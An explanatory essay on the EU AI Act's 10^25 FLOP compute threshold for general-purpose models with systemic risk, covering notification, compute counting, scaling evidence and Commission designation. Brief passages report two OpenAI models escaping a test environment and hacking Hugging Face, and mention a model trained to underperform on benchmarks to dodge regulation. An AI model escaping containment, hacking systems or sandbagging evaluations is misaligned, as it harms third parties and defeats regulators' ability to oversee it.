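# The EU AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

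## What does the 10^25 threshold do in law?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules depend on how AI is used, with stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. One chapter instead sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The duties apply to the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

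The chapter has two tiers, and a model's tier depends mostly on one number. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal values, called parameters. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If the total, called the training compute, exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and its provider moves to the upper tier. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model there by an individual decision, called designation, and it can change the threshold. It has not changed the threshold so far. *Article 51* in the Commission's online edition, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

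### What each tier requires

The Act does not set a compute threshold for the lower tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the Act's chapter on general-purpose models even at 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller model is covered if it really is general. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

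According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider covered by the chapter must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

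The upper tier adds four duties. Under the Act's text, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

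These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. It can also now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

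### From compute to systemic risk

Article 51(1)(a) sets the test for the upper tier, and it does not mention compute. A model belongs in that tier if suitable technical methods, such as benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition defines these, at point 64, as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Because the test is relative, capabilities that count as high-impact in one year may be ordinary two years later. The European Commission likewise does not read the definition as a fixed level of capability.

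A relative test is hard to apply without agreed measurements, and as of July 2025 the Commission had not specified any. Article 51(2) avoids this problem by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. A model below the threshold could in principle still satisfy Article 51(1)(a) on its merits. In practice, nothing would start the procedure, because the Commission's guidelines say a provider's duty to notify is triggered only by crossing the threshold or by a large modification of a model already classified as having systemic risk.

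Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, whether "actual or reasonably foreseeable", to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the model.

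The words "reasonably foreseeable" in the definition let the Commission act on a harm that has not happened yet, provided that someone could sensibly have predicted it. Without them, the definition would be of little use for the dangers the Commission has most in mind, which should be prevented before they first occur. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of questions and answers, gives as examples a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and a loss of control over autonomous models.

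The legal argument therefore has two steps, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Article 51(2) presumes only the first. *Recital 111* in the European Commission's edition, part of the explanatory preamble, combines both steps and describes a presumption that the model carries systemic risk. It also calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks.

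### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The compute threshold was added late in the legislative process. Neither the Commission's original 2021 proposal nor the positions that Parliament and the Council took into their final negotiations classified models by compute. By October 2023 the idea was under discussion, and Google (2023) objected in a position paper that compute, training data and user numbers were all "unsuitable" as criteria. Google wanted the rules to apply only to models deployed in high-risk applications.

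On 28 November 2023, the Council's presidency sent member states a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its presumption started at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the final figure. It also had a second presumption for any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which the final Act does not keep as an automatic trigger. The text required model evaluation from all providers of general-purpose models, while the final Act requires it only from providers of models with systemic risk. Ten days later, negotiators reached a political deal that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

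Little on record explains why the threshold is ten times lower. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early commentary on the deal, reports that negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26, and mentions a prominent paper of July 2023 that had offered 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off. In a question-and-answer sheet from the days after the deal, reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commission said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini", whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough. It called FLOP a "first proxy" and allowed for the number to go up or down. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, the Commission added at a press briefing that it had not written the rules with certain companies in mind and that companies were best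 placed to judge whether they were covered.

That explains which models the threshold covers. It does not derive the number from any level of danger, and the Commission did not claim that it does.

### When a provider expects to cross the line

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies allocate the hardware for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then, before the model is built. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the total during training and afterwards.

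Providers notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, through a secure platform described on the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The notification gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and the method used to calculate it.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likens this to the Digital Markets Act, under which large platforms can contest their "gatekeeper" status before the European Commission instead of having to go to court. The Commission reads the provision as allowing two lines of argument.

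A provider can deny that its model has high-impact capabilities. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results or, for a model not yet trained, forecasts of them, and it strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. It then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, taking into account how far the compute exceeds 10^25. This comparison makes the Act's word "exceptionally" a little odd, because if the threshold stays at 10^25 while the best models improve, providers just above it will have a better case each year, and there will be more of them.

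Alternatively, the provider can concede the capabilities but deny the risk, which looks much harder. The Commission does not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep assessing. Its guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

The Commission then decides and gives reasons. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If it rejects the arguments, the model stays in the upper tier, and the upper-tier duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, not retroactively. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later, so the duties can return.

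Once its model meets the condition, a provider must comply with the full upper-tier duties, even if it has filed excellent arguments against the classification. The duties apply until the Commission answers, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. Staying silent is worse, since the Commission can designate a model it discovers itself and fine the provider for failing to notify.

### Counting the operations

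All of this depends on the provider's own count of training compute. The European Commission accepts any counting method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and it describes two such methods.

One method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an H100, a common AI training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. In its earlier questions and answers, the Commission cited the research group Epoch AI and put the cost of such a run in the tens of millions of euros.

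The other method works from the model's design. For a standard language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter costs about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the model to correct it.

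Take Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, does the same calculation and rounds the result to 4 × 10^25. The model's training compute is more than three times the threshold, but it would have been below the 10^26 threshold in the presidency's draft of November 2023. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to 6.3 × 10^24, so the presumption does not apply to it under the current threshold.

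The formula covers only the training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute. Recital 111 includes everything meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, and names pre-training (the main run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). If a provider has a model generate 100 samples of text and keeps the best ten for training, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It also counts later training by the same provider, even after release, because it treats this as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later.

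Providers can leave out some large uses of compute: evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model's outputs, they also need not count the parent's original training. This exclusion may matter a great deal, because training the parent can take far more compute than training the smaller model.

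The 30% tolerance also blurs the line. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The European Commission does not want each of them to become a provider, so it asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it checks whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 threshold for an entirely new model. If the original model is classed as having systemic risk and the modifier neither knows nor can estimate its training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier of the Llama model who knew the original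 total could therefore use almost four times as much compute before crossing the line as one who did not.

A company that modifies a model with systemic risk, using more than one-third of the compute used to train the original, takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission. Few modifications were that large in 2025, and the Commission calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

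The one-third rule can exempt a company whose training takes a model's cumulative compute above the threshold. Suppose a model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so on the indicative criterion the second company is not a provider and does not have to notify the Commission. If the original provider had done the same extra training, it would have had two weeks to notify. The Commission could still decide that the second company's modification had changed the model significantly, but only if it learned of the modification.

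## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

The fullest technical defence of the threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It gives four reasons for using training compute. More capable models have generally needed more of it. Providers can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders can in principle check it without learning how the model works. Training with more compute also costs more, so the rule falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply. The study is not an official statement of the Commission's position.

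Heim and Koessler (2024) make much the same case in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title and one author in common. They add that compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model much weaker.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want it used only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer inspection. They want evaluations of those models to then determine which safeguards they need. Erben and colleagues want the filter to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Neither work treats 10^25 FLOP as a measure of danger. The EU already uses user numbers as a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly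 users in the Union.

A training compute threshold can be a useful filter even if compute doesn't rank models accurately by capability, but it fails if many of the most capable models fall below it.

### Scaling laws

A language model in training repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad those predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. In simplified form,

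loss ≈ A × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and A and b are constants that researchers fit to data. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%, whether the increase was from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP or from 10^24 to 10^25. More complete versions add a floor that no amount of compute removes. These regularities are called scaling laws, although they are only patterns in past models and could break down if training methods change.

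The Act is concerned with a model's capabilities, which are harder to predict from compute than its loss is. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

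Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, sees this gap as a central problem. She led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that scaling laws have held only for loss, and that researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. To predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear, a regulator has to extrapolate much further than the data allow. She grants that some abilities are more predictable, such as writing code, which has improved fairly smoothly over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

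### Do larger training runs produce better models?

Hooker also collects cases in which small models beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from an average of 39% to 77%.

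These cases are good evidence that size does not guarantee quality, but they are weaker evidence against a compute threshold. They compare parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter one uses about the same compute. Falcon and BLOOM were also not the most capable models of their day, so beating them does not show that small models can overtake the leaders. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

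*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among models from major developers. On average, ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, after correction for lucky guesses.

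Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This number is the best statistical support for the threshold, but it comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, the best at the start of the period (Llama 2 70B) and the best at the end (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier.

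In the same regressions, ten times more compute roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer among the smaller half of the major developers' models, but multiplied them by only 1.6 among the larger half. Compute is therefore a weaker guide to differences between large models, which are the ones the threshold has to classify.

Efficiency also varies within a single company, where one model can use its compute 40 times more efficiently than another. Two equally capable models could therefore use 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Compute can still distinguish a frontier model from a typical small one, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when their totals differ by a factor of three.

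### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods, but the rate of improvement is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at a factor of two to six per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, estimates a factor of about six per year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

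The differences matter a lot for a fixed threshold. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers can reproduce it below the 10^25 threshold after about three years and four months if efficiency doubles every year, or after about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the usual example. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives

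6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the threshold. Erben and colleagues themselves cite it as an example of developers reaching a given level of capability with less compute.

Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold should track the frontier, not a fixed level of capability. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to do larger training runs rather than to reduce compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year and says that the largest have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. As long as this continues, the most advanced models will be far above the threshold, and those below it will mostly match what earlier models could do. For smaller models that are nevertheless dangerous, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power of designation.

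The reply fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, but it includes the concession that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may be able to do everything that put an earlier model in the upper tier.

Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains favour the largest developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known innovations from small models and measured how much more compute they then needed to perform as well. An earlier study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain they could reconstruct came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute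 grows. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

Mertens and colleagues find larger efficiency gains below the frontier. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score fell fiftyfold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Both results can be right because Gundlach and colleagues mostly study how efficiently models learn to predict text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect later fine-tuning and help from stronger models. The benchmark result is more relevant to the Act, which applies to the finished model, and it is also less favorable to the threshold.

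### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and a system may also generate several answers and choose the best. This inference-time compute is not part of the training total. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques can match the performance gain from using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

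In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, which is not one, scores 2.09 on the paper's capability scale despite its very large training run, while o3-mini, a much smaller OpenAI reasoning model, scores 2.29 at its high-effort setting. For comparison, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year.

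Training a model to reason uses compute that counts towards the threshold, but it can improve the model by more than the added compute would suggest. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of R1's training compute went to the stage after pre-training. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP made up the other 80%, R1's total would be only about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. They add that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a large share.

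*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that users could bring a model below the threshold up to the level of models above it by running it for longer. The paper adds that extra computation stops helping at some point unless researchers find ways to use it. A GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. Including inference in the compute counted toward the legal threshold would also be awkward, since the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

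Erben and colleagues reply that inference happens downstream and so lies outside a threshold aimed at developers. That is a reasonable answer to who should count the compute, but it does not address whether the count still predicts capability. They acknowledge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities "has weakened", and name reasoning, synthetic data and frequent model updates among the causes. They still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment.

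They also write that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones through further training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, because the largest training runs were still growing. Mertens and colleagues cannot settle the matter, because they excluded ten reasoning models for lack of data on inference. When they included those models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor.

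### Learning from other models

When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, part of the smaller model's ability comes from compute used for the larger one. Experts disagree about how much of that compute to count towards the smaller model's total.

Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of that model. They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the result took about 10^11 FLOP, so leaving out the search would exclude more than 99% of the computation.

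They would not count the compute used to produce synthetic text that any other model could learn from, which they compare to preparing an ordinary dataset. A developer may generate ten or a hundred answers for each one it keeps, and an outsider cannot tell how many. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed systems whose developers have not published their compute. The Commission nevertheless counts the compute used to produce such text unless the text is publicly accessible.

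Heim and Koessler propose counting even less, only the compute used in pre-training, because scaling laws describe pre-training and later stages usually add about 1%. The second reason has since weakened, because DeepSeek-R1's later stages added 20%.

All three approaches exclude the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total. Erben and colleagues doubt that a rule could sensibly include it. Even complete records would not show what share of it each smaller model had inherited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its efficiency estimates because compute used elsewhere could distort the relationship between a model's own training compute and its capability, but a regulator cannot leave them out in the same way.

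### Measuring and checking the total

No standard method exists for measuring training compute across different kinds of models. The Commission lets providers choose between a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, but Erben and colleagues propose that they report both. For 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A large difference would give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

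The study's main text combines the two estimates using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), but its annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number. If a provider reported 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. The Commission avoids this problem by accepting a single estimate.

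Researchers also disagree about how to count compute for models like DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. Hooker would count all the "experts", the parts such a model switches between, because its final performance depends on all of them. If that means putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula, DeepSeek-V3's total rises from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. But most of those operations never took place, so the larger number is a measure of the model's size.

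Disagreements of this kind matter less for a model at 10^26 FLOP than for one near the threshold. Deliberate under-reporting is a more serious problem, and comparing two estimates from the same provider catches it less easily than it catches mistakes. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that summarises Hooker's case, accepts that outsiders can verify compute. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers own their chips, and a provider could split its work between several clouds.

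Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The results of Mertens and colleagues make this less promising. If models from one company can differ fortyfold in efficiency even when their compute is accurately reported, a surprisingly good score is weak evidence that compute was underreported.

### Would another measure do better?

Benchmarks are the obvious alternative, since they test capabilities directly. Their main drawback as a trigger is that they can't be run until training has produced a model, and the Commission wants to hear about it earlier. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most recent benchmarks also saturate within one to two years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to tell them apart. Combining many benchmarks into one scale, as that paper does, makes saturation less of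 a problem but still requires a model to test.

A low score can also mislead. Erben and colleagues point out that a model may fail a task it could do if testers phrased the question better. A provider that wanted to avoid regulation could also train its model to underperform. These weaknesses matter less once a model is under scrutiny, which is why Heim and Koessler would use compute first and capability tests afterwards.

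Spending follows compute closely but is harder to determine. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million in chip rental, well below the Commission's estimate. A spending threshold would have to specify whether salaries and failed experiments count, and regulators would have to keep adjusting it as chips became cheaper. The volume of training data is simple to state, but it is only one of the two factors in the compute formula and doesn't reflect the data's quality. Hooker cites many studies in which developers got the same performance from less data by choosing it better.

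Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP total for algorithmic efficiency. In principle, it would track capability better than FLOP alone. But the adjustment requires an agreed rate of algorithmic progress, and current estimates range from no improvement to sixtyfold a year.

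## What does compute miss about downstream harm, and can designation make up for it?

Downstream harm is harm that arises once others adapt, deploy or use a model. It depends partly on the model's capability, but also on who uses the model, which tools they connect it to, how many people rely on it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A provider can't know most of this when training ends. Training compute is the same whether the provider releases the model to a few vetted laboratories or to the whole internet. So even if compute measured capability perfectly, it would not measure downstream harm.

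*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. It calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and considers capabilities a better proxy. Some industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to apply such a limit, so the paper favours the same sequence as Heim and Koessler, with compute first and capability tests afterwards.

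Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose none. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that less advanced models already cause harm. For example, people use image generators to make fake nudes of real women and children. They also describe harms that no single model causes. If many banks use models trained on similar data, the models may all react to a market shock in the same way and make it worse, a risk that measuring any one model's compute could not reveal.

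### Who has to look for the harm?

Defenders of the threshold can accept all this and still argue that, if nobody can foresee how a new model will cause harm, it helps to have a trigger that doesn't depend on foreseeing it. The 10^25 FLOP threshold decides who must investigate, without banning a model or establishing that it is dangerous. If the model proves harmless, the investigation was unnecessary. Even Hacker and colleagues, who think the Act defines systemic risk badly, accept that a compute threshold could serve practical purposes, such as giving companies a clear rule and sparing small ones. They object to treating it as a statement about where systemic risk can arise.

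Carey thinks the Act has turned uncertainty about AI into a legal category without reducing it. The threshold doesn't identify the harms the law should prevent, and because the Commission can keep revising it, lawmakers have put off the real decision about risk. He compares it to EU fishing rules that set mesh sizes to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the larger fish, because this left a smaller gene pool for breeding large ones. To me, the comparison seems to favour an adjustable threshold, since a fixed list of AI harms could go out of date in the same way.

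Carey's argument about who investigates is stronger. Providers assess their own models, and they helped shape the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Carey expects them to concentrate on risks they can quantify and test. According to Hacker and colleagues, the final Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks through a more general process, but it is uncertain whether they will take large-scale discrimination or false information seriously.

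The provider may also have trouble finding downstream harm, because it must assess the model's systemic risk but may know little about how people use the model in systems built by other companies. Carey notes that those companies mostly have only transparency duties unless their system falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. A company that knows how a hospital or an employer will use the model may therefore have no duty to assess systemic risk.

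The AI Office can check providers' work, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Classification alone did not prevent this harm. The EU is investigating, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

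Below the threshold, the defence fails for the simpler reason that no provider has to investigate systemic risk. The Act relies on designation to find the dangerous models there.

### How designation works

The European Commission explains that some models may present systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. Article 51(1)(b) allows it to place such a model in the upper tier if either its capabilities or its impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has to make the case for including a model below the threshold, whereas the provider of a model above it has to argue that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier.

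The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts it appoints for renewable two-year terms. Anderljung, who with co-authors calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, is a member. *Article 90* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the panel issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the provider. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, in Springlex's reprint of the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of all members for an alert, or 31 votes when the panel is full.

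After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then demand documents or evaluate the model. The alert doesn't oblige the Office to do either, or the Commission to designate the model.

The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when deciding whether to designate a model. The preamble, as reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for an "overall assessment" of them. Carey criticises the Act for giving the criteria no weights, but the Commission can change the criteria without a new legislative procedure.

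The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it six months after the designation. Under Article 52, the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider could point to a fall in user numbers, for example, or to the release of much better models. An argument that the original decision was wrong would not qualify, so the provider would have to make it in court. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

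### What the criteria add to compute

The criteria, which Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reprints, cover both the training of a model and its later use.

| Annex XIII criterion | What it adds about downstream harm |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters; size or quality of training data; training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Nothing directly, since all of these describe training |
| Types of input and output, for example biological sequences | What kinds of misuse are possible |
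| Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | What the model can do when connected to other software |
| Reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact from 10,000 registered business users | How many companies a failure could affect |
| Number of registered end users | How many people a failure could affect |

The criteria on tools and users address much of what compute omits. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". This matters for AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as answer questions. The Annex sets no number for end users, though Carey gives a figure of one million.

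User counts are still a crude measure of harm. A model with 10,000 small shops as customers meets the presumption of high impact, while one that runs in the control rooms of 20 electricity grids does not. People who download an open model and run it on their own computers may not register with anyone, so the count may miss them. None of the criteria covers how strong defences are, such as how quickly hospitals and power companies repair their software.

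The Commission can learn a model's training compute before the provider builds it, but can measure the model's reach only after release. By the time the Commission designates a model because of its reach, millions of people may already depend on it. Tools that customers add later also can't be assessed before release.

To apply the criteria consistently, the Commission needs ways to measure them. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six external studies on this, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* covers the user criteria. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* addresses how to compare models with the most advanced ones, which the Commission must do to determine whether a smaller model is equivalent. A study of safety benchmarks examines their role in evaluating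 systemic risks, which general tests of knowledge or reasoning may not reveal. The studies are meant to inform the Commission's work and do not bind it.

### What does the Commission have to prove?

There is a legal dispute about what designation requires, which better measurements would not settle. Article 51(1) states that a model "shall be classified" in the upper tier if it meets any of the listed conditions, and it doesn't separately require proof of systemic risk. The Commission describes the test in the same way. On this reading, high-impact capabilities are enough under Article 51(1)(a), and equivalent capabilities or impact are enough for designation.

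Hacker and colleagues argue that a model belongs in the upper tier only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the law would classify one of the most advanced models as risky even if near-perfect safeguards made it safe. Article 52(2) gives their reading some support, because it lets a provider escape the upper tier by showing that its model presents no systemic risk. Their example is less persuasive, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for leaving the upper tier.

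The dispute changes little above the threshold, because the provider has to disprove the risk anyway. It could matter much more for designation, because if Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission would have to show that a model's risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

Hacker and colleagues consider several meanings of "specific". If it meant that weaker models must not pose the same type of risk, hardly anything would qualify, because people can already use older models for cyberattacks and disinformation. If it only meant that the most advanced models must have the capability in question, even ordinary text generation would count, and so would the false statements it produces. They would like the law to be that broad, but conclude that it requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

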